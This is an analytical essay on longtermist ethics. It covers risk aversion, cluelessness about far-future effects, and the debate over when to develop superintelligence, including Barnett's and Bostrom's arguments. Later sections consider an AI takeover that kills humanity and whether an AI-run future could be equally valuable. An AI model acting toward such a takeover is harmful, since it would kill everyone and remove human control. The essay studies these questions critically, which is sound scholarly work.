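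This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes a project that saves 1,000 people virtually impossible from the start. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 saves 1,000 lives and the rest save 2. If a high estimate is ten times as likely for an exceptional project as for an ordinary one, a project with such an estimate has about a 1 per cent chance of being exceptional. It then saves about 12 lives in expectation and easily beats bednets. Karnofsky's method shows that funders should lower speculative estimates, often drastically, but the size of the reduction depends on how rare they think enormous opportunities are. Using a prior taken from ordinary charities means assuming that preventing extinction resembles ordinary charity, which longtermists deny.

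### Risk aversion and a terrible future

Greaves and MacAskill say that aversion to risk usually strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew finds that it can weaken that case if some futures are worse than extinction. He accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but replaces expected value with a theory by Lara Buchak that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes.

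In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. The weight is the probability of doing at least that well, raised to a power *k*, minus the probability of doing strictly better, raised to the same power. If *k* is 1, the result is ordinary expected value. If *k* is 1.5, a birdwatcher would value a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 new species about as highly as seeing 35 for certain. Pettigrew regards this as moderate risk aversion. He models four possible futures and assigns one unit of value to each year of an extremely happy life.

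| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if *k* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A charity that makes extinction less likely raises the chances of all the other futures in proportion. In expected value, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 gains about a billion units. But a risk-averse person gives the long happy future only about a fifth of the weight, even though it is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. For that person, the added chance of misery outweighs everything else, and supporting a charity that worked towards a peaceful end to humanity would be better than doing nothing.

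Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In his example, a climber leads eight people roped together, and five of them would accept the danger of going on to the summit. He thinks she should still turn back, because when a decision could seriously harm others, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, so he concludes that anyone choosing on humanity's behalf should be too.

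He does not urge anyone to act on this. Many readers will take the result as evidence against the utilitarian assumptions, and he leaves open whether they should. People who believe in rights would rule out working for extinction whatever the result of the calculation. Someone who values art and knowledge for their own sake, as well as happiness, might count the long happy future as three times as valuable, which is enough to reverse the result when *k* is 1.5.

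Pettigrew shows that the result holds under large changes in the risk of extinction and in how much a charity can alter it. It is much more sensitive to other assumptions. By my calculation, prevention is the better choice in his model if *k* is below about 1.41, which corresponds to valuing the birdwatcher's gamble at 38 species instead of 35. It is also better if the miserable future has a probability of 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, or if both long futures are more than ten times as likely as he assumes. Beckstead allowed a 1 per cent chance that our descendants would last a billion years, so many longtermists would start with probabilities well outside the range in which the argument works.

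The model also leaves out an option that a risk-averse person should prefer. Suppose a charity could remove a hundredth of the chance of the long miserable future, perhaps by making a permanent dictatorship less likely, without affecting the other dangers. With *k* at 1.5, this would be worth more than a thousand times as much as raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and it would not reduce the chance of a happy future.

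## Whether anyone can predict the far-future effects of acting now

The calculations so far assume that work to prevent extinction makes it at least slightly less likely, and that other spending doesn't affect it. Both assumptions could be wrong. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story from the priest Max Tremmel about Johann Kühberger, his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau. As a boy, Kühberger had rescued another boy from drowning in the Danube, and he said that the boy was Adolf Hitler.

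The philosopher James Lenman raised the general problem in 2000. If we judge actions by their consequences, we have to count all of them, including those many centuries away. We can foresee only the earliest ones, and the rest probably matter far more. We would have to judge even the small decisions that led Kühberger's parents to meet partly by everything that followed from the rescue. Lenman concluded that consequences give us very little guidance about what to do. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no sufficient reason to think that an action's total long-run effects are good rather than bad.

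### When unknown effects cancel

Greaves replied in 2016 that some unknown effects need not affect our decisions. Suppose a driver stops to let another car out of a side street. The delay changes when several people get home, and so perhaps which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might be a tyrant. But driving on could lead to a tyrant just as easily. If each choice has a one in a billion chance of producing a tyrant who kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 either way, so the driver can ignore them.

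These effects cancel only in expectation. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, points out that the actual consequences of two actions are very unlikely to cancel out, but this doesn't prevent someone from choosing between them by expected value.

Bednets are a harder case. They save children, so the population may grow. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since more people put more strain on the natural world but also produce more inventions. There is evidence on both sides and no reason to think it balances exactly. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and her answer to the driver's problem does not solve it.

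### Effects that fade and effects that last

Many people would reply that the effects of an action eventually become too small or too unpredictable to matter. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no rational choice would rely on a forecast more than a few centuries ahead. If he was right, we could ignore Lenman's problem, but longtermists would also lose their reason to act.

The forecasting record gives Moore some support. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell to little better than chance about five years ahead. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the predictions were still better than chance, and that nobody has a set of forecasts covering more than a century to draw conclusions from.

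Longtermists reply that they don't need to forecast the events of the year 10,000 if they concentrate on the persistent states described earlier. The difference such a state makes also has to be important. A corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, but it won't matter to anyone. The alternative to the state has to last too. Extinction meets these conditions unusually well. A new constitution meets them less well, since later generations could repeal it or might have adopted it anyway.

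### How quickly later events cancel an effect

Tarsney tests this reply by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

Those benefits end when some later event makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived to take its place. Let *r* be the yearly rate of such events, *p* the increase in humanity's chance of surviving the first thousand years, and *V* the value of civilisation per year. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected benefit is roughly

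*pV*/*r*

To estimate *p*, Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of it by at least one percentage point. People will work 10¹⁶ hours in that time, and a million dollars pays for about 20,000 of them, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 6 billion years of healthy life lived each year, the research beats public health only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million. He thinks expecting such a low rate would take a lot of optimism.

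The results change greatly if humanity settles other stars. Settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed fill a growing sphere, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. Making *r* ten times smaller can then make the research 10,000 times as valuable. The threshold for *r* rises to about 1.35 in 10,000, equivalent to the limit of 1.34 per cent per century mentioned earlier. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of public health.

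| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for *p*. The hypothetical $10 billion programme cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million for every million dollars, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's value. If the research raised the chance of surviving the thousand years by that amount, it would beat public health even on Earth as long as *r* was below 0.6 per cent a year. The discouraging results in the Earth column therefore depend at least as much on the estimate of what money can achieve now as on events in the far future.

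Nobody knows which column or row is right, and Tarsney thinks we should spread our credence widely. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million. The research is then about 47 times as good as public health. But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million possibility in which the money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference, so the overall chance is 1 in 50 billion billion.

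Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but does not defeat longtermism for people who maximise expected value. Those who reject fanaticism have more reason to worry, because the case for longtermism may depend on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. He favours preventing extinction over reforming institutions, and suggests that longtermists think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

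He assumes in his model that the research helps. But *p* is the difference between two probabilities, so it could be negative, and cluelessness is largely uncertainty about its sign.

### Why two charities may be impossible to rank

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the bednets without hesitation.

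Mogensen doubts that they are entitled to. He represents a donor's belief by imprecise probabilities, the committee described earlier, and adopts the maximality rule, under which one act is better than another only if every member agrees that it is. Suppose a donor has $1 million, enough to buy bednets that save 250 children. The members disagree about whether the bednets' effects on population and technology will make extinction more or less likely. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the wishes save nobody and have no effect on extinction.

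| A member's view of what the bednets do to the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, with 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 1 in 10 trillion | 250 | 1,250 |
| No effect | 250 | 250 |
| Raise it by 1 in 10 trillion | 250 | −750 |

A change of 1 in 10 trillion in the chance of extinction is worth 1,000 lives when 10¹⁶ are at stake. The third member therefore prefers Make-A-Wish, the committee is split, and the donor may give to either charity. Doubling the number of children saved would not end the split, because the third member would still expect a net loss of 500 lives. A single member is enough to prevent a ranking if they think the bednets raise the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40 trillion.

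Mogensen is not recommending Make-A-Wish. He admits that he can't prove the evidence supports such a wide range of views, and relies on intuition for that claim. A donor with a single set of probabilities could avoid the problem. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* takes this approach and treats the question about bednets as still involving only one probability function. If the donor gives the three members equal weight, the bednets save 250 expected lives. But if she gives the third member half the weight and the others a quarter each, the total is exactly zero, and it is hard to say what evidence would favour one set of weights over the other.

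The maximality rule also seems to permit too much. By the same reasoning, the donor need not prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that spreads it. Mogensen is inclined to think that his conclusion is false and that the argument contains a mistake nobody has found. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that the rule permits a very wide range of actions, but attributes this to the aim of judging actions by their effects on everyone for all time. It adds that an uncomfortable result is no reason to change our beliefs about the evidence. That is right, but such a result is a good reason to reconsider the aim.

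### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni and others argue that the most important consequences of an action may be ones that nobody has imagined, a problem they call unawareness. Suppose a donor is considering a campaign to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. She can study its likely effects on crops and rainfall. But its long-run effects on wars, political systems and later technologies could matter much more, and some of these may come about in ways nobody has thought of.

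Greaves and MacAskill suggest treating this as ordinary uncertainty, by giving a probability and a value to "something else". That value is hard to choose. If the campaign's known effects are worth 100 units, a 10 per cent chance of something else worth anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 adds between −1,000 and 1,000 to the expected value.

Setting the value of an action's unforeseen effects to zero would need a justification. New technologies may have brought more unforeseen harms than benefits, which is a reason to choose a negative value. But people may notice arguments for doing nothing more readily than arguments for acting, which is a reason to choose a positive one. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin recommend learning from how past surprises turned out. This can work for a new pesticide, but nobody has a record of projects and their results over a million years. Benjamin Franklin's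 gifts to Boston and Philadelphia had effects for generations, which shows that a plan can last but not that anyone can predict whether its total effects will be good.

Greaves and MacAskill offer an example that favours their critics. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. The example is a weaker objection to work on preventing extinction, because a medieval ruler who had somehow saved humanity from dying out would have made modern science possible without having to foresee it.

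DiGiovanni sets two tests for strategies that aim to keep humanity's options open. Having more options must lead to a better future, and the strategy must actually preserve them. AI safety research would fail the second test if it helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Leaving the problem to better-informed successors doesn't avoid the first test, because it assumes that they will do more good than harm. Unawareness is a reason to be much less confident in longtermist projects, but it doesn't show that they are harmful or that something else is better.

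### Setting some consequences aside

A donor who accepts all this still has to decide how to use her money. In 2025 Kollin and colleagues proposed "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing by the rest. In the two-charities example, the donor would ignore the possible effects on extinction and save the 250 children. Bracketing usually favours helping people in the near future, where the effects are clearest. It assumes that the other consequences give her no usable reason either way, not that they add up to zero.

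This is close to how sensible people already behave, but it requires a total utilitarian to set aside nearly everything she thinks is at stake. Her choice can also depend on how she groups the consequences. Suppose a policy will cost either Ann or Bob $10 and give the other $15, and nobody has any idea who will gain. If the donor sets aside the effect on Ann because it is unclear, and then the effect on Bob for the same reason, she ignores a certain total gain of $5. A workable rule therefore has to specify which consequences to consider together.

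### When nobody knows whether the future will be good

Cluelessness can also apply to the value of survival. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers people who have no idea whether the far future will contain more happiness or more suffering. It argues that, for them, every possible utopia is matched by an equally plausible dystopia. The future then has a 50 per cent chance of being good and an expected value of zero.

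A poor forecasting record is not enough to support that conclusion. Most people try to make their own lives better, which is some reason to expect a good future rather than a bad one. It is a weaker reason to expect a good future for those who lack power. Factory farming has grown along with human prosperity, and people in a future economy might treat conscious digital minds the way people now treat farmed animals.

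The paper works out what this ignorance would mean for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion proposal to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. Let *C* be the cost, *N* the expected number of extinctions per century, *L* the years of life at stake and *R* the fraction of the risk removed. The cost of saving a year of life is then

*C*/(*NLR*)

If the far future has zero expected value, then only people alive now count, and *L* falls from 10¹⁶ years to 4 × 10¹¹ (50 years for each of 8 billion people). *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that the proposal then misses the $100 benchmark set by the best global health charities on five of six estimates of the risk. But if the future is just 50.1 per cent likely to be good, it finds that the proposal beats the benchmark on most of them.

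The 50.1 per cent threshold looks much too low. If good and bad futures are equally large, a 50.1 per cent chance of a good one makes the expected gain only 0.2 per cent of 10¹⁶ years. The table applies the formula to the same risk estimates as before, between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century.

| Chance that the future is good | Expected years at stake | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
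| 100% | 10¹⁶ | $18–50 |
| 75% | 5 × 10¹⁵ | $35–100 |
| 50.1% | 2 × 10¹³ | $8,750–25,000 |
| 50% | 4 × 10¹¹ (living people only) | $440,000–1.25 million |

On these estimates, the future has to be between 59 and 75 per cent likely to be good before the proposal matches the charities. This is a real constraint, although many people would put the chance higher. If the future could hold 10²⁴ people, almost any excess over 50 per cent would be enough, so doubts about the value of the future most weaken longtermist arguments that make cautious assumptions about its size. These doubts don't affect a case based on the deaths of people now alive.

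### Whether bednets or extinction are exceptions

People often argue that we should help those who need it now because the far future is unpredictable, but this argument needs another premise. If future generations count and nobody can judge how our actions will affect them, the total effects of bednets are as unclear as those of any long-term project. The missing premise could be a person-affecting view, bracketing, or a government's special duty to its present citizens. A donor who accepts one of these can justifiably prefer funding bednets to granting wishes, but she may also have good reason to fund work to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive.

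Preventing extinction is more plausibly an exception for those who still want to count everyone. Suppose the donor's committee must choose between spending $10 billion on bednets and spending it on a programme to prevent extinction, and all its members agree that the future is worth having. Scaled up from the earlier example, bednets would save 2.5 million children and might change the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion in either direction. Even the member most favourable to bednets credits them with only 12.5 million expected lives. If the members think the programme would cut the risk by somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million, the member least favourable to it still credits it with 100 million. Every member therefore prefers the programme, so it ranks above bednets under the maximality rule, even though the members disagree widely about how much it would reduce the risk.

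The ranking no longer holds if even one member thinks the programme would raise the risk. This is unlikely to be a problem for asteroid searches, because it is hard to see how finding asteroids would make an impact more likely. But research on dangerous viruses might lead to an accidental release, and work on AI safety might speed up AI development, so a reasonable committee could well be split about both. Mogensen also doubts that there is good evidence such efforts achieve their aims. The committee would also disagree if one member expected the future to be bad, because that member would consider a programme worse the more it reduced the risk.

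Greaves and MacAskill would respond with the case of a hostile AI, where a vast civilisation would exist either way and improving it would still be worthwhile. *Axiological Cluelessness* replies that, if the future's expected value is zero or lower, only preventing astronomical suffering would still be enormously important. This is too narrow, because turning a mediocre future into a very good one could be worth just as much. But anyone who tries to improve a civilisation that will exist anyway has to know which values or institutions would still be better in a million years. Longtermists turned to extinction partly to avoid making that kind of forecast.

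## When long-term arguments are applied in some cases and not in others

Longtermists treat extinction as a special case because its effects last. Critics suspect that people choose which cases count as special to suit their conclusions. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, has argued in two essays that supporters of an AI pause do this. Some arguments for speeding up AI can be criticised on the same grounds.

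### Housing, medicine and war

In January 2026 Barnett wrote that, outside debates about AI, almost nobody accepts reasoning about billions of years. Housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. Patients don't choose operations, and governments don't accept devastating wars, for their effects a billion years from now. He thinks people should judge AI policy the same way, by effects they can predict, such as faster medical progress.

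Longtermists can reply that they select cases by how long the effects last, not by subject. Extinction persists, while the effects of a housing rule fade or could be either good or bad. They apply the same reasoning to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Barnett's example of war is still awkward for them. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a war that killed 10 million people but lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in a million would save 10 billion expected lives. Most longtermists would refuse to start it. They could say that starting it would break a serious moral constraint, or that nobody could know the war would lower the risk. The second answer is an equally good argument against an AI pause if the effects of a pause are just as hard to foresee.

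Barnett accepts the long-term argument for deflecting asteroids. A large enough impact could leave the Earth without intelligent life, so deflecting an asteroid that size makes it more likely that life will eventually spread through space. He therefore doesn't reject billion-year reasoning altogether. Like longtermists, he requires a lasting and predictable effect, but they disagree about whether delaying AI has one. Barnett thinks a delay might only postpone a world run by AIs.

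He also knows of no historical case in which general caution about a momentous change proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. This is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to look back if too little caution had caused it.

### If AI replaces humanity

In a 2025 essay, Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI relies on the astronomical waste argument without meeting its conditions. An asteroid could end civilisation for good, whereas AIs that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and settle the galaxy. A total utilitarian has no basic reason to care which species fills the future. Barnett concludes that people who treat the two disasters alike value the human species for its own sake. He agrees that killing eight billion people would be terrible, but regards it as a loss to those people and not to the far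 future.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly supports him. It isn't limited to *Homo sapiens*, so human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if the AIs that replaced us flourished.

One reply is that AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no wellbeing. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI risk believe consciousness depends on computation, so they should expect advanced AIs to have it. The reply is especially hard to defend for anyone who uses the largest estimates of the future population, such as 10⁴⁵ or 10⁵⁴, because those are counts of minds running on computers. They could say they meant digital people much like us, but they would have to explain why other AIs would feel nothing.

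AIs might also be conscious and pursue things of little value, or cause enormous suffering. Barnett says we know too little about AIs' future goals to assume that they would do worse than humans, and that they might do better. But ignorance alone doesn't remove the far future from the calculation. Let *v* be the expected value of a future run by AIs, as a fraction of the value of one run by humans. Counting only the far future, preventing an AI takeover is worth 1 − *v* times as much as preventing an extinction that leaves nobody behind.

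| Value of an AI future (*v*) | Future lives gained by cutting takeover risk by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion |
| 0.9 | 100 billion |
| 0.999 | 1 billion |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −100 billion |

The table assumes 10¹⁶ future lives. A utilitarian who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI civilisation would feel nothing, and that it would otherwise be as good as ours, has a *v* of 0.9 and therefore a very strong reason to prevent a takeover. If she thinks AIs would do slightly better than humans, she should welcome being replaced, which Barnett doesn't propose. The long-term stakes disappear only if *v* is almost exactly 1 or if, as he also argues, a delay wouldn't change who ends up running the future.

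Other people simply prefer that humans survive. One commenter on the essay said so, and another argued that we have only our own values to judge a future by. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. This is a good test of whether the preference is impartial, but people can reasonably care about their own kind without claiming to be impartial.

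The replies about consciousness, worthless goals and suffering are compatible with utilitarianism, though each needs evidence about what AIs will be like. The preference for human survival conflicts with utilitarianism. Someone who relies on that preference can still oppose a takeover, but can't use the figure of 10¹⁶ lives as support, because it comes from a theory that gives humans and equally happy AIs the same value.

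### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive and finds that they would often gain by accepting a high risk of extinction. The two results are consistent, and he had already noted in 2003 that the answer could be different if only living people counted. The later result still surprised readers who knew him for his work on preventing existential risk.

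Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

1. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. This is roughly the difference between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30.
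2. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
3. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years if *x* is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

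The limit depends mostly on the second step. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

### What the fuller models change

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the yearly rate at which the risk falls. In the basic version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

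(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the figure is about 19 per cent. Bostrom then adds a 3 per cent discount rate, a life twice as good after the launch, and a mild aversion to risk. The first column of figures applies each version to the original choice between launching now and never launching, and the other columns assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

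| Version of the model | Highest risk at which "now" beats "never" | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and a better life | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With risk aversion as well | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

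Discounting alone cuts the 97 per cent figure by more than half. The delays in the table vary less, but they can change a lot when safety research is slow. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay is zero in the first version and 29 years in the second.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. In many of these versions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can run safety tests, the best plan is to let the results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. Old, sick and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the delay. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence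 would lengthen it. In one case with a 50 per cent risk, a sharp fall in death rates lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

All of these versions overstate the harm of short delays. Bostrom represents 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the population. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, using 0.76 per cent in the basic formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The exact answer would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age.

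If the same formula counts all future generations, deaths from old age hardly matter, and the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 0.07 per cent a year from causes other than AI. If superintelligence would remove that danger, the best delay is more than 30 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.65 per cent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly weighs the danger of waiting against that of launching. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

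### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's statement that he adopts only one perspective as a "deniability clause". If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one view implies, while other readers conclude that humanity should hurry. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for studying this view now and leaving future generations for later work, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that work is done.

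He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a serious omission if the paper is a guide to policy, because a patient can agree to risky surgery, but superintelligence, if it went wrong, would also kill everyone who had refused the risk.

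Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting standpoint is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible view, and he did the same for the impersonal standpoint in earlier papers. He added that the simple model is not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable".

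That last reply is hard to reconcile with the paper, whose table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". Bostrom also calls surgery the appropriate analogy in his conclusions without restricting the claim to one standpoint. But he states the restriction at the start and says at the end that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström's criticism of the presentation is therefore fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of the method, because philosophers often examine one view at a time.

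It is also unclear how much people care about later generations. One commenter pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and leave debts for future ones. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

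Even a modest concern for later generations can lengthen the wait before launch. A commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would reduce their life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent.

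### Where to stop counting

Longtermists who argue for reducing existential risk by multiplying a small probability by 10¹⁶ lives will usually refuse to pay Pascal's mugger, who promises an enormous reward in exchange for money. That can be consistent, because there is some evidence that asteroid searches and vaccines reduce risk and almost none that the mugger will keep his promise. Infinite value is harder to set aside, because by the same reasoning a small chance of it would outweigh even 10¹⁶ lives.

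Some people avoid this by capping value or ignoring very small probabilities. They then have to do the same when they calculate the value of preventing extinction, even though this can greatly increase how much a programme has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what he calls "mundane" matters and leaves out "arcane" ones, including infinite ethics, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and digital minds with moral status. He thinks the arcane matters are important but would obscure simpler points. He notes that if he included them, life expectancy might be infinite with or without superintelligence. In the forum discussion, he describes his earlier papers, including the one from 2003, as mostly mundane too. Yet the largest figure in the 2003 paper was for minds running on computers. Its conclusion didn't depend on such minds, but anyone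 comparing the two papers should exclude the same matters from both.

Total utilitarianism also counts the wellbeing of animals, and leaving them out can change the sign of the total. Suppose feeding each future person required ten farmed animals, and each animal's life was a tenth as bad as the person's life was good. Then 10¹⁶ human lives would add no net value to the world. A longtermist could reply that animals feel less than this, or that farming them will soon end. Either might be true, but the second reply is itself a forecast about the values and technology of the far future.

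### Numbers for benefits but not for harms

Barnett rejects billion-year forecasts about AI, but he relies on a forecast that it will bring rapid medical advances. He thinks a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, well short of a billion. The table compares the expected deaths caused by each delay with the expected lives saved among the 8.2 billion people now alive.

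| Delay and cut in risk | Deaths from delay if AI would certainly end all deaths at once | Deaths from delay if there is a 10% chance of that | Lives saved by lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, 10 points | 62 million | 6.2 million | 820 million |
| 10 years, 1 point | 620 million | 62 million | 82 million |

Both of Barnett's judgements are right if AI would certainly end death as soon as it arrived, but the second is wrong if the chance of that is below about 13 per cent. Barnett himself gives a reason to doubt quick results, in reply to a commenter who hoped that narrow medical AI would be enough. New treatments need industries to make and deliver them, as MRI scanners needed plants that produce liquid helium on a large scale. Barnett expects general-purpose AI to build such industries, but that would take time, and any estimate of how long is another forecast about something that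 has never happened.

He is more convincing when he argues that people who take superintelligence seriously as a danger should not dismiss claims about its cures as hype. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume that it would be extraordinarily capable, and an AI that capable could also cure diseases and end poverty. This doesn't make the benefits and harms equally likely, because an AI won't necessarily do everything it can do.

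Barnett also says that the probability of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. His evidence is that current models mostly behave well, and that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and learned from accidents. This is good evidence about failures that leave survivors, but not about a failure that kills everyone. Someone who demands hard evidence before accepting an estimate of 10 per cent should also demand it for a very low estimate.

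Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause could backfire, from secret military programmes to a drift towards totalitarian control, but gives no probabilities. Opponents could list just as many ways in which haste could backfire. A person might have a reason to place the burden of proof on one side, but they should say so before comparing the two.

### Dividing a decision between moral views

People can also use long-term arguments selectively because they are unsure which moral theory is right. For example, a funder with 10 billion dollars might give total utilitarianism a 10 per cent chance of being right and a person-affecting view 90 per cent. The money could buy bednets that would save 2.5 million children, or fund a programme that would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. The programme is worth 10 billion lives under total utilitarianism and 8,200 under the person-affecting view.

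The funder could treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and weight each theory's values by her credence in it. The programme is then worth about 1 billion lives, far more than the alternative, and would still be worth more if her credence in total utilitarianism were only about 1 in 4,000. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the theory with the largest numbers, which is the problem of tiny probabilities again. The method also assumes that a life saved is worth the same amount on both theories, which she can't establish from either theory.

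In a moral parliament, which Bostrom mentions in defence of his paper, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it. If the delegates only voted, 90 of every 100 would choose bednets and the utilitarians would never win anything. The usual proposal is that they bargain, with each side giving way on what matters least to it. The timing of superintelligence suits such a bargain. In the commenter's version of Bostrom's model, living people gave up a tenth of their expected years and the risk of extinction fell by two thirds. Delegates for future generations would make large concessions on other issues to get that reduction.

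Splitting the money is simpler. Holden Karnofsky has defended this approach, called worldview diversification, for the foundation Open Philanthropy. If the funder divides her 10 billion dollars in proportion to her credence in each theory, 9 billion buys bednets for 2.25 million children. The other billion cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, assuming the effect is proportional. This isn't the best use of the whole sum under either theory, but it does a lot of good by the standards of both. The shares are somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on how she divides up the worldviews, and some decisions, such as whether to launch superintelligence, can't be split.

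A difference in role can also justify using long-term arguments selectively. Shulman and Thornley can, without contradiction, exclude the astronomical waste argument from decisions about government budgets and still use it when they decide where to give their own money.

### A test for consistency

Any of these arrangements can also serve as an excuse. A reader can check an argument, including one of their own, as follows.

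1. State the reason for counting or ignoring the far future as a general rule that doesn't mention AI.
2. Apply the rule to other cases, including at least one where the result is unwelcome.
3. Count the same beings in every case, whether they are future people, animals or AIs.
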